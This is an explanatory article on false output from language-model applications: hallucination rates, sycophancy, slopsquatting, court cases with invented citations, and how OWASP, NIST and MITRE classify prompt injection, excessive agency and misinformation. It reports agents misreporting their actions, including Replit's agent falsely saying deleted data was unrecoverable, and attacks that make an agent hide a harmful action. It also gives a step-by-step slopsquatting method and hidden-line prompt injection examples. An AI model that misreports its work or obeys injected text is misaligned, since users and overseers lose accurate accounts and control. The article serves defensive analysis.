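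The tests behind these figures differ in at least four ways, so the figures don't show that models are ten times as reliable about software as about history.

SimpleQA consists of hard trivia questions, while a request for code usually requires well-known packages that appear in the training data thousands of times.

In the package study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages among those it mentioned, 5.02%, but the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, 2.15%. The second figure counts refusals as responses without an invented package, and the model refused 31.51% of the requests. Excluding refusals raises that figure to about 3.1%.

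A hallucination rate can mislead readers when its denominator isn't stated. Live in the Future, a blog, reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Since these figures add up to more than 100%, the hallucination rate must be the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to somewhat under 39% of all the questions.

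**Permission to abstain.** GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers on the same SimpleQA questions rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when the prompt told it always to make its best guess. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) notes that models that abstain more tend to answer the easier questions, so it compares models at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions they answer.

Moon compared two automatic graders with hand-checked labels on 240 replies. An LLM agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, and a text-matching program agreed on 83.8%. The program often missed abstentions that a model had not stated plainly at the start of its reply.

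All the models named here are older than Opus 5, so newer ones may do better. The refund assistant also has an easier task than recalling a fact about a nineteenth-century vice-president, because it answers from a policy passage in its context. The shop could take 300 real customer questions, have an employee write the correct answers, and record how often the assistant is right, is wrong or declines to answer. The test should include some questions that the policy doesn't answer, to check whether the assistant abstains when it should.

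### Agreeing with the user

A model may state a falsehood because the user stated it first, which developers call sycophancy. Suppose a customer writes, "Since your policy gives me 60 days, I'll send the machine back next week." The policy passage in the context allows only 30 days, but the assistant replies that next week is fine.

The model's answer depends on everything in its context, so the customer's claim can make a reply that agrees with it more probable. Training on people's ratings can strengthen this tendency if the raters prefer replies that agree with them. Fetching the right document isn't enough to prevent this error, because the model already has the fact. An abstention threshold may not prevent it either, because a confident claim from the customer could also raise the model's estimated probability that 60 days is right.

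SimpleQA can't detect sycophancy, since its questions don't include anyone's opinion. A sycophancy test would include each question twice, once worded neutrally and once with a user's false opinion added, and count how often a correct answer becomes a wrong one. It would also need cases in which the user is right. A customer who writes that her kettle has a cracked lid has seen the kettle, so an assistant would be wrong to trust the order record's "delivered in good condition" over her account.

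### False reports by agents

When the refund assistant writes "I have refunded £38 to your card," it generates that sentence in the same way as any other. Customer service messages often end like this, so the sentence may be probable even if the payment failed and the customer will be waiting for money that isn't coming. The payment code might have returned an error that the model overlooked, or the request might have timed out without confirming whether the money moved. In a long conversation, compaction might have dropped the failed attempt from the summary.

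An agent can also misreport the state of a system, as Replit's coding agent did when it told Jason Lemkin that his deleted data could not be restored. If he had believed it and given up, the false report would have made the loss permanent.

An attacker can also deliberately cause a misleading report. Dziemian and colleagues analysed attacks that made an agent hide a harmful action from the user. Even if the agent's final answer contains no false sentences, the 2026 definition covers it because it is incomplete.

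Unlike a wrong birthday, these errors are about facts for which the application has a reliable record. The payment provider's response shows whether the refund went through, so the shop's code can write that line of the e-mail and leave the rest to the model.

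## How false output comes to be acted on, and how to check it

A false sentence usually costs nothing until someone or something acts on it. Suppose an application gives N answers a month and a share e of them are false. If people or programs act on a share a of the false answers, and each such action costs L on average, then

monthly loss = N × e × a × L

For example, the refund assistant might answer 2,000 questions a month about the shop's policy. If 2% of the answers are false, customers act on half of those, and each one acted on costs the shop £30 in postage and complaints, the monthly loss is 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × £30 = £600. A better model lowers the error rate, while a check between the answer and the action lowers the share of false answers that customers act on, even if nobody knows why the model was wrong.

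### People who take the answer on trust

OWASP's standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

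Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer, and that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its site, including a chatbot's answers, and that a customer has no reason to know that one part of the site is accurate and another is not. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them, and it awarded him damages for negligent misrepresentation.

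By this reasoning, acting on a false answer isn't always overreliance. The customer who posts his coffee machine back on day 45 wasn't careless, and the shop could owe him money. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but a shop would be unwise to count on blaming its customers.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) had a duty to check the cases they cited. They used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline, and their submission cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's summary in *AI Hallucination Cases*, they stood by the cases when the court questioned them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge found bad faith and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for failing as gatekeepers and "doubling down" as well as for the original error.

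The case became famous, and Willison (2025) recalls thinking that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, which he now calls naive. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content a model made up, usually false citations. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. Between those dates it grew by about five cases a day.

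The database gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. It also misses cases because, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), courts probably overlook many invented citations and don't mention all the ones they notice, and most court decisions come from state trial courts, where researchers can't easily find them. The number of cases may be growing partly because more people use chatbots and more judges look for errors. Still, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) reports 574 U.S. cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, so publicity and fines have not stopped the practice. Litigants without a lawyer were responsible for 60% of the U.S. cases.

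More readers won't necessarily catch false output. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026) describes a Californian couple's dispute over a Labrador. One lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm missed the error and cited the same cases, including in a draft order that a judge then signed. Each reader may have assumed that an earlier one had checked, and a case looks better established when both sides cite it.

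A warning about a specific document can fail too. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them.

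People act on false output partly because it is fluent. Brent Britton, who sells software for checking citations, says in The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings, new tech tools aim to keep* (2026) that "eloquence implies truthiness". Readers also often take a careful format as a sign of careful work, which is reasonable when a person had to look up a case to cite it. Charlotin notes that legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily produce a fake one.

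Court cases can't show how much fluency matters, because they contain no comparison with clumsily written falsehoods. The closest experimental evidence concerns programmers. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which developers using AI wrote less secure code and had a false sense of security about it. That research and Anthropic's study, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, suggest that people check too little, but neither isolates the effect of wording.

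Researchers could test the effect of wording by showing different people the same answers, some true and some false, and varying only the style, the stated confidence or the warning. They would have to count rejected true answers as well as accepted false ones. Suppose a reader accepts all of 100 answers, ten of which are false. With a warning at the top of the page, he rejects half of the true answers and half of the false ones, so he accepts only five false answers but rejects 45 true ones. The warning has halved his overreliance without making him better at telling true answers from false ones. It is worthwhile only if he then looks up the 50 answers he rejected and that takes little time.

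A model's stated confidence can help a user choose which answers to check, but only if the model is right more often when it states higher confidence. Even then, the stated figure may be too high, since the large models that Kalai and colleagues tested were overconfident.

### Package names that models invent

Programmers install most Python packages from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. `pip install` followed by a name downloads whatever PyPI holds under that name. Anyone with an e-mail address can register an unused name, and according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

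An attacker can therefore profit from a model's errors:

1. The attacker asks popular models thousands of programming questions and collects the package names they suggest.
2. He looks the names up in the registry and keeps those that nobody has registered, preferably ones that a model suggests repeatedly.
3. He registers some of these names and uploads malicious code under them.
4. A developer asks a similar question, and the model generates one of the names.
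5. The developer installs the package, and the attacker's code runs with access to the developer's files and keys.

The attacker never contacts the developer or puts any text into the model's context, so a filter against prompt injection has nothing to detect. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming the attack "slopsquatting" in April 2025. The name combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", an older attack that relies on people mistyping a package's name.

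Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement. They gave 16 models about 19,200 programming tasks in each language, except that two models did only the Python tasks, and collected 576,000 code samples. Half the tasks were based on Stack Overflow questions and half on descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They then compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm as of January 10, 2024.

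Of 2.23 million suggested packages, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, and these had 205,474 different names. The rate of nonexistent packages averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

How often the same invented name recurs matters more to an attacker than the overall rate of invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can easily find the names that recur every time, and many developers who ask the same question will receive them.

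Most invented package names came from only one of the 16 models. The 2026 replication found 104 names that all five of its models invented, so a package registered under one of those names could reach customers of several AI companies. The paper suggests shared training data is one cause, because tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name.

Registries can block new names that closely resemble popular ones, as npm does against typosquatting, but this gives limited protection against invented names. In the 2024 study, 13.4% of invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, and almost half differed by six or more. But 54 of the 104 names that all five newer models invented were one character away from a registered package, so the names most useful to an attacker may also be easier to block.

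Several tests show that package names invented by models attract downloads. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models often suggested `pip install huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist. He published a harmless package under that name, and Willison (2024) reports that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. According to the security company Aikido, Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects, so not all of the downloads came directly from a model's suggestion.

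In January 2026, Aikido found another example, `react-codeshift`, which a model had apparently made up by merging the names of two real npm packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name appeared in instructions for AI agents and spread as people copied them. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that 237 code repositories contained it. Aikido registered the name before an attacker could, and downloads followed.

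The evidence of actual attacks is weaker. Root.cz describes PhantomRaven, from October 2025, as one of the first large malicious campaigns that researchers linked to invented package names. In August 2026, attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) connects their plausible names with hallucinations, but a plausible name doesn't prove that a model suggested it. In a clearer case, reported in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026), a coding agent recommended a malicious package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn. The engineer checked the package by hand, as a company rule required, found a code repository only a few days old with almost no downloads, and did not install it.

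The 2026 replication also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had been registered within about six months. At least one of the 25 contained malware. The contents of most are unknown, and researchers may have registered some to keep attackers out. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Most invented names therefore still lead to a harmless error message, but registration is free and one popular name could be enough for an attacker.

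A hallucinated package name is harder to notice when an agent runs the install command, whether or not the package exists. A developer who tries to install a nonexistent package sees "not found" and learns that the model was wrong. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that an agent reads the error and tries something else, so the developer may never hear about it. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent continues with its task. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers have used this technique to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

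### Programs that act without a reader

A false statement can also lead to an action without anyone installing a package or reading a reply. In the original refund assistant, it could happen like this:

1. A customer asks how long she has to return a coffee machine. The model answers "60 days", although the policy allows 30.
2. When the case closes, the model writes a summary saying that she has 60 days, and the application stores it.
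3. She writes again on day 45 and asks for her money. The application loads the summary into the context.
4. The model treats the 60 days as something the shop has already decided, and requests `issue_refund`.
5. The payment code receives a real order number in the right format, so it pays.

The customer was honest and the software worked as written. A support worker who read the summary might have remembered the real limit, but the payment code doesn't check that limit. The redesigned assistant avoids this loss because it stores no written summaries and its refund service checks the delivery date.

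OWASP warns in its 2026 edition, as quoted by Invicti, that when output drives a tool call, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Invicti gives the example of an assistant that checks a company's code for problems. The assistant reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change the live system, it might break working code while trying to fix the supposed flaw.

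An agent is more likely to rely on a false claim during a longer task. If it takes 20 steps, each relying on a new claim with a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, assuming the errors are independent. Later results may expose an error, but the agent may also interpret them to fit what it has already written.

### Is misinformation a security risk?

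The case for including misinformation in a list of security risks can be set out in four steps:

1. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Improper changes damage integrity whether or not anyone intended harm.
2. False output can lead people and programs to make improper changes, such as recording a refund that the policy does not allow or installing hostile code.
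3. Every model produces some false output, so a developer can foresee this and put a check between the output and the action.
4. An application without such a check therefore has a weakness that can damage integrity, which makes it a security weakness.

One objection is that these errors, though harmful, are quality defects rather than security problems. A printed returns policy with the wrong number of days also misleads customers, but few people would ask the security team to investigate it. Security work mostly deals with adversaries who look for the worst case, while quality work reduces average error. If every harmful mistake counts as a security problem, the category covers most software failures and no longer helps anyone decide what to fix.

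One reply is that attackers do use these errors, as slopsquatting shows. jinnu92, an online guide to OWASP's entry, separates hallucinations from falsehoods that an attacker induces and says the two need different defences. Slopsquatting doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the model invents the package name unaided and the attacker only has to predict it. An error that looks like a quality defect can become part of an attack once someone notices that it recurs.

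OWASP also argues that a risk doesn't need an attacker. In one of its scenarios, a company offers a medical chatbot without making sure it is accurate enough, patients come to harm, and the company loses a lawsuit. The scenario shows that the harm can be serious, but not that it is a security harm. A defective medical device can also injure patients, and people usually call that a safety problem.

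Premise 2 is also weaker for some of OWASP's examples than for others. In the Air Canada case, the airline gave a customer bad information and he lost money, which is a matter for consumer law. Nobody gained access to data, changed a record improperly or made a service unavailable. The invented package fits the premise much better, because hostile code ends up on a developer's machine. The refund on day 45 does too, because the shop's payment record now includes a payment that its rules forbid.

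The argument therefore supports a narrower category than OWASP's. False output is a security matter when it can trigger an action or change a record that others depend on, or when an attacker can predict it and profit from it. A false answer that only misinforms its reader may do just as much damage, but it can be adequately described as a quality defect. The shop has to prevent both. Its security team can protect the refund tool and the software supply, and the people responsible for customer service can test the answers. Neither problem will be checked if each team assumes the other is handling both.

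### What retrieval and training can fix

OWASP's first remedy in the 2025 edition is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and legal research tools were an early test of it. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that these tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% despite using RAG. The Daily Record compares "about 17%" for specialised tools with "up to 88%" for general ones, which exaggerates the benefit by setting the best specialised result against the worst general one. The products have changed since, so these rates are out of date, but a search can still miss the right case and a model can still misread the case it receives.

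A model can introduce errors into work that was correct. A Maryland law firm told a judge that its lawyers had researched real cases in Westlaw, a legal database, and then used a closed AI system to edit their briefs. The tool introduced inaccurate quotations. The firm has stopped using it on documents that contain citations.

Newer results on invented packages also show that RAG reduces the problem without removing it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models. The share of Python packages that did not exist fell from 24.7% to 11.5% with RAG and to 19.3% when the model always chose the most probable token. It rose to 32.3% with DoLa, a method that changes how the model calculates token probabilities. Developers should therefore measure a method's effect on their own task before adopting it.

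Spracklen and colleagues compared RAG with training on two small open models. Their version of RAG searched 65,000 statements about what popular packages could do and added the five most relevant to the prompt. These are the shares of invented packages:

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| RAG | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| The model reviews its own suggestions | 13.0% | 25.5% |
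| Fine-tuning on valid answers | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning appears to reduce invented packages the most, but it roughly halved DeepSeek's score on a test of working code, from 51.4% to 25.3%. A developer who looked only at the number of invented packages would miss this. CodeLlama's score fell much less, so the size of the drop depends on the model and the training.

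### Asking the model again

CodeLlama tended to classify almost any package name as valid, so having it review its own suggestions barely helped. In a separate recognition test, the other three models identified invented names with over 75% accuracy, but even a model that reviews well may share the errors of the model that wrote the answer. In *Mata*, the lawyers asked ChatGPT for copies of the cases it had invented, and it produced them.

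OWASP's *LLM09*, the 2023 entry on overreliance, recommends comparing several responses to the same prompt. Kalai and colleagues found that a similar check reduced wrong answers to trivia questions. This kind of check works when a model guesses differently each time, but it would miss the invented package names that appeared in all ten reruns, which are also the names an attacker is most likely to register.

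Abstention has the same limit, because a model may repeat an error with high confidence. It helps with questions the policy doesn't cover, but much less with a false claim the model consistently produces.

### Checking citations and packages by code

Code can look up a citation in a legal database without relying on the model. Legal Reader reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings, of which 53% were invented citations, 20% were false quotations and 26% misrepresented a real case. A program that checks only whether a case exists could catch the invented citations. If it also searches each opinion for the quoted words, it could catch up to 73% of the errors. To catch misrepresented cases, someone has to read the opinion and judge whether it supports the argument.

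These are upper limits, because the database may be incomplete. Many state trial court decisions are in neither of the main commercial databases, so a program could flag a real one as invented. The shares also count only errors that courts noticed. Misrepresentations are harder to spot than missing cases, so they may be a larger share of all errors.

Checking that a package name exists can give false assurance, because the check passes once an attacker has registered the name. It can also approve the wrong package when there is no attacker. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model that recommends `pip install tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. That package exists, but it formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`, which programs load with `import tabula`, and this probably explains the confusion. Schipper also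 looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of packages invented by models, and all four existed on PyPI.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Their detector first checks whether a package exists, then classifies it by ten features of its name and registry record. Half of the suggestions it flagged were existing, low-quality packages with names like those of well-known projects, all of which an existence check alone would have accepted.

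*PackMonitor* (2026) moves the check earlier and aims to stop a model from generating an invalid name. Any such method depends on its list of valid names. If the list is a copy of the whole registry, it will include the attacker's package once the copy is updated.

A list of packages that someone at the company has reviewed is safer. The agent can install anything on the list, and a person checks the age, publisher and source code of any other package it requests. Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists blunt and say they need constant updating. That criticism is fair for a public coding assistant that must serve every kind of project, but a shop's developers may add only a few new packages a month, so the extra work is small.

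Some attacks will get past a reviewer, so it also helps to run new packages where they can't reach passwords or customer data. Blocking installation scripts isn't enough. Loupia reports that the packages in the August campaign had none and infected a computer when a program imported them.

### A false promise of a refund

Suppose a customer writes 45 days after delivery to ask whether he can still return an opened coffee machine. The redesigned assistant drafts this reply: "Yes. Post it back this week and we will refund your £95." The policy allows 30 days. The table shows what different remedies would do:

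| Remedy | Effect on the false promise |
|---|---|
| RAG retrieves the returns policy | Makes the promise less likely, but the model can still misread the policy or agree with the customer |
| The model abstains when unsure | Prevents it only if the model's confidence is low |
| The model drafts two replies and the code compares them | Catches it only if the drafts disagree |
| Code checks that the policy clause in the reply exists | Misses it, because the clause is real and says 30 days |
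| The refund service refuses orders over 30 days old | Stops the payment, but the customer has already posted the machine |
| A notice says that AI replies may contain errors | Leaves the check to the customer, who may have no time or reason to make it |
| An employee reads the draft | Catches it if she compares it with the policy and the delivery date |
| Code calculates the deadline and writes that sentence | Prevents the error in that sentence, but not elsewhere in the reply |

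The refund service protects the shop's money but not the customer. A claim has to be checked independently before anyone acts on it, and here the first action is the customer's trip to the post office.

The shop's code has the delivery date, so it can add 30 days to calculate the return deadline and insert a fixed sentence, such as "The last day to return this machine was 14 May." The model writes the rest of the reply. Someone still has to update the 30 in the code when the policy changes, or every deadline will be wrong.

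The code should also check the text the model wrote. It can hold back any draft that mentions a refund, an amount of money or a number of days, and send it to an employee with the policy passage and the order record. Seeing the evidence beside the claim helps the employee check it faster than a general reminder to be careful would. Providing only a link is a weaker safeguard. Air Canada's chatbot gave a false answer that included a link to the correct policy.

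This filter will hold back many harmless drafts and miss some false ones. For example, it would miss "Don't worry, there's still time", which contains none of the words or numbers it looks for. The shop could test the filter on 300 old questions, including some from customers just outside the 30 days, and count the false promises it misses and the minutes employees spend on false alarms.

If a false promise still reaches a customer, an employee should be able to honour it. Refunding £95 and taking back a used coffee machine would probably cost the shop less than a dispute over who should have known the policy.

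## Failures that belong to more than one category

The assistant's false promise about the coffee machine was the model's own guess, but a hidden line in an e-mail could also have produced it. The customer would still have made a wasted trip to the post office, and the incident would then be prompt injection as well as misinformation.

OWASP's definitions make this kind of overlap unavoidable because each describes one feature of an incident, and an incident can have all three. Prompt injection is typically an attack, and it can make the model write a falsehood or request a payment. Excessive agency is a weakness in the application's design. Misinformation is a failure of the model's output and of how people or programs use it, whatever made the output false.

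Sorting things into groups that don't overlap requires a single basis, such as colour for cars. The groups "red cars, diesels and taxis" are based on colour, fuel and use, so a red diesel taxi belongs in all three.

### Three questions about an incident

Instead of asking which category an incident belongs to, an investigator can ask three separate questions:

- Did untrusted input steer the model?
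- Could the application do more than its task needed?
- Did a person or program believe a false statement?

Each answer can be yes or no regardless of the other two, so there are eight possible combinations.

Untrusted text "steers" the model when the model uses it in a way the developer did not intend for text from that source. Influence alone does not count, because every e-mail influences the assistant's reply. The shop's developer wants customers' e-mails to supply complaints and requests, but not to change the refund rules.

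The question about excess is harder to apply to a single incident, because a weakness exists before anything goes wrong. The original refund assistant always had a payment key that was valid for any past order, including when it gave a customer the wrong opening hours. It is more useful to ask whether the harm would have happened without the excess. If so, the excess still needs fixing but didn't contribute to the incident.

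A program "believes" a statement if it acts as though the statement were true. Incomplete and unsupported statements also count, because the 2026 definition of misinformation includes them.

### Four invented cases

All four cases involve the redesigned refund assistant.

A repair firm offers a free complaint letter on its website. The letter contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to reply that the shop's guarantee does not cover cracked lids. A customer whose kettle has a cracked lid copies the letter into an e-mail to the shop without noticing the line. The shop's assistant gives her the false answer, and she pays the firm to repair a kettle that the shop would have replaced. This is prompt injection because untrusted input steered the model, and misinformation because the customer believed a false statement. It is not excessive agency, because the assistant only replied to the customer,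 which is part of its task.

A customer asks when her £38 kettle will arrive. The order record shows only a delay, but the model fills in a form with "lost in the post" and "refund". The refund service pays her, and the kettle arrives the next day. This failure involves both misinformation and excessive agency, because the model made a false statement and the refund service acted on it. Nobody had manipulated the model, so there was no prompt injection.

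This case may also involve excessive agency, depending on what the task needed. The shop chose to pay refunds of up to £50 without approval because checking each one would take too much of an employee's time. If that choice was reasonable, the application had no more autonomy than its task needed. But the service could have checked the courier's tracking record automatically, at almost no cost, so a reviewer could reasonably call the missing check excessive autonomy.

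**The altered manual.** The shop has added suppliers' manuals to the documents that the assistant searches. Someone alters one of them to say that a kettle's electric base can be rinsed under a tap. The false passage contains no instruction to the model. When a customer asks how to clean his kettle, the assistant repeats the passage accurately, and he rinses the base and ruins it.

This was misinformation, because the customer believed a false statement. It wasn't excessive agency, because excess permissions made no difference. Whether it was also prompt injection is harder to decide. OWASP's 2025 definition covers any input that alters the model's output in unintended ways, and the developer didn't intend the assistant to give dangerous cleaning advice. But the developer did intend it to repeat facts from manuals, which is what it did. If this counted as prompt injection, an honest misprint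 in a manual would too.

The altered manual also fits other entries on the OWASP list. According to Respan, data and model poisoning now includes false data that an application retrieves while it is running. Vector and embedding weaknesses would also apply if the attacker had worded the passage to rank first in the search for many unrelated questions. Respan notes that many such attacks succeed without any instructions in the retrieved text.

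A customer returns a coffee machine on day 20 and asks for his £95 back. The model fills in the form correctly, and an employee checks the case and approves the refund. An hour later she learns that the manufacturer would have replaced the machine for free, and wishes she had offered that instead. The answer to all three questions is no, so the application did not fail, even though the employee regrets her decision.

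| Case | Did untrusted input steer the model? | Did excess agency contribute? | Did someone or something believe a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair firm's letter | Yes | No | Yes, the customer |
| Parcel that wasn't lost | No | Arguable | Yes, the refund service |
| Altered manual | No, except on a very broad definition | No | Yes, the customer |
| Regretted refund | No | No | No |

Misinformation appears in three of the four cases, and its cause is different in each. A filter for hidden instructions might flag the repair firm's letter but would find none in the altered manual.

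### How one label per incident distorts the counts

Suppose an investigator asks the three questions about 100 invented incidents and gets these answers:

| Questions answered yes | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Steering only | 10 |
| Excess only | 15 |
| Falsehood only | 30 |
| Steering and excess | 20 |
| Steering and falsehood | 5 |
| Excess and falsehood | 15 |
| All three | 5 |

The number of incidents in each category depends on the counting rule:

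| Counting rule | Prompt injection | Excessive agency | Misinformation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give each incident every label that fits | 40 | 55 | 55 | 150 |
| Give one label, choosing prompt injection first, then excessive agency | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Give one label, choosing misinformation first, then excessive agency | 10 | 35 | 55 | 100 |
| Split each incident equally among its labels | 24 | 34 | 42 | 100 |

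Prompt injection comes first under one of the single-label rules and last under the other, although the incidents are the same.

Using several labels avoids that problem but makes it easy to count incidents twice. The 150 labels describe only 100 incidents. To recover the true number, one has to subtract the incidents that each pair of categories shares and then add back those that all three share. With P, E and M for the sets of incidents in the three categories,

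|P ∪ E ∪ M| = |P| + |E| + |M| − |P ∩ E| − |P ∩ M| − |E ∩ M| + |P ∩ E ∩ M|

which gives 40 + 55 + 55 − 25 − 10 − 20 + 5 = 100. A reader can do this only if the publisher reports the overlaps as well as the category totals.

Public accounts do not include which rule OWASP used, but the project could largely answer this question by publishing the count for every category. If the counts totaled more than 6,639, some incidents must have had more than one label.

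The vote may have a similar problem. A practitioner who worries about hidden instructions that make an assistant leak customer records could vote for either prompt injection (the cause) or sensitive information disclosure (the result). Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused harm. If voters tend to think of causes and the classifiers sort by results, the vote and the data will differ on prompt injection even if everyone agrees on what happened in each incident.

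Overlap also makes the high count for misinformation harder to interpret. The count treats small and large losses alike, so it doesn't support the conclusion that Mend.io, a security company, draws from it, that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. It also can't rule out attackers, because some of these rules would count an attack like the repair firm's letter as misinformation.

OWASP has tried to separate some neighbouring entries. In Respan's account of the 2026 edition, wrong output belongs under misinformation, unsafe use of output under improper output handling, and checks on model input under prompt injection. These boundaries help a developer decide which entry to read about a particular check, but one incident can still fall under several. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that the guidance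 emphasises that the risks increasingly overlap. Invicti adds that OWASP treats hidden context exposure as making other risks worse. For example, an attacker who learns a tool's schema can write a more precise injection.

### How NIST and MITRE divide the same risks

Other organisations have avoided some of this overlap by classifying only one kind of thing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, current edition 2025), from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks. It describes an attack by several independent features, including the attacker's goal and what the attacker can access or control, so NIST doesn't have to choose between them. The goals are to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. In the kettle e-mail, the attacker controls a text that the model will read and wants to violate integrity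 by obtaining improper refunds. If the hidden line asked for another customer's address instead, the method would be the same but the goal would be to compromise privacy.

NIST AI 600-1, a 2024 guide to managing the risks of generative AI, separates false output from the reader's trust in it, whereas OWASP's misinformation entry combines them. The guide lists twelve risks, many of which involve no attacker. False output comes under "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, and overreliance comes under "human-AI configuration". "Information integrity" covers content that blurs fact and fiction or that people could use in large disinformation campaigns. Prompt injection comes under information security.

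MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, including prompt injection. It also has techniques for discovering what a model hallucinates and for publishing something under a name that a model made up, which together describe slopsquatting. ATLAS includes hallucination only as something an attacker can exploit.

MITRE's other catalogue, CWE, sorts software weaknesses. CWE-1427 is the weakness behind prompt injection. An older entry, CWE-250, covers programs that run with more privileges than they need, which was a familiar problem long before LLMs.

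This table shows where three problems with the refund assistant would fit best:

| Framework | What it sorts | Hidden line steers the model | Payment key works for any order | False answer without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks | Indirect prompt injection | No category of its own | Outside its scope |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | Information security | No category of its own | Confabulation |
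| MITRE ATLAS | Adversaries' techniques | Prompt injection | No technique until someone exploits it | Outside its scope |
| CWE | Software weaknesses | CWE-1427 | CWE-250 | CWE-1426, if the application should have checked the output |

A classification that sorts only one kind of thing leaves gaps. NIST AI 100-2 and ATLAS both cover attackers who plant false data, so they cover a kettle manual that someone altered on purpose but not one with a supplier's printing error, although the customer ruins his kettle either way. Confabulation doesn't fit either case well, because the model repeated the manual accurately.

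OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten entries to nine frameworks. According to Invicti, these include ATLAS, CWE and NIST AI 600-1 but not NIST AI 100-2. The appendix can help a company find related guidance, but related entries aren't equivalent. For example, a supplier could fix the weakness in CWE-1427 as fully as possible and still leave the assistant with a payment key for every past order.

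### Component or actor?

The 2026 edition limits the LLM list to models that are components of an application, and leaves models that are actors to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the ten entries on the agentic list, which have the codes ASI01 to ASI10. The kettle e-mail, with its hidden line about five refunds, fits at least three of them:

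- Agent goal hijack (ASI01), because text that the agent read changed what it was trying to do.
- Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02), because the attacker turned a legitimate refund tool to an illegitimate purpose.
- Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), because the payment key was far too broad.

The e-mail also counts as both prompt injection and excessive agency on the LLM list. A security tester could truthfully report five findings about this one e-mail, and a company that added up findings from both lists would count it five times.

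Mend.io suggests deciding which list applies by asking whether an AI component can call tools, whether it carries state between sessions, and what it can write to and what lies downstream. The original refund assistant is clearly an actor by all three criteria.

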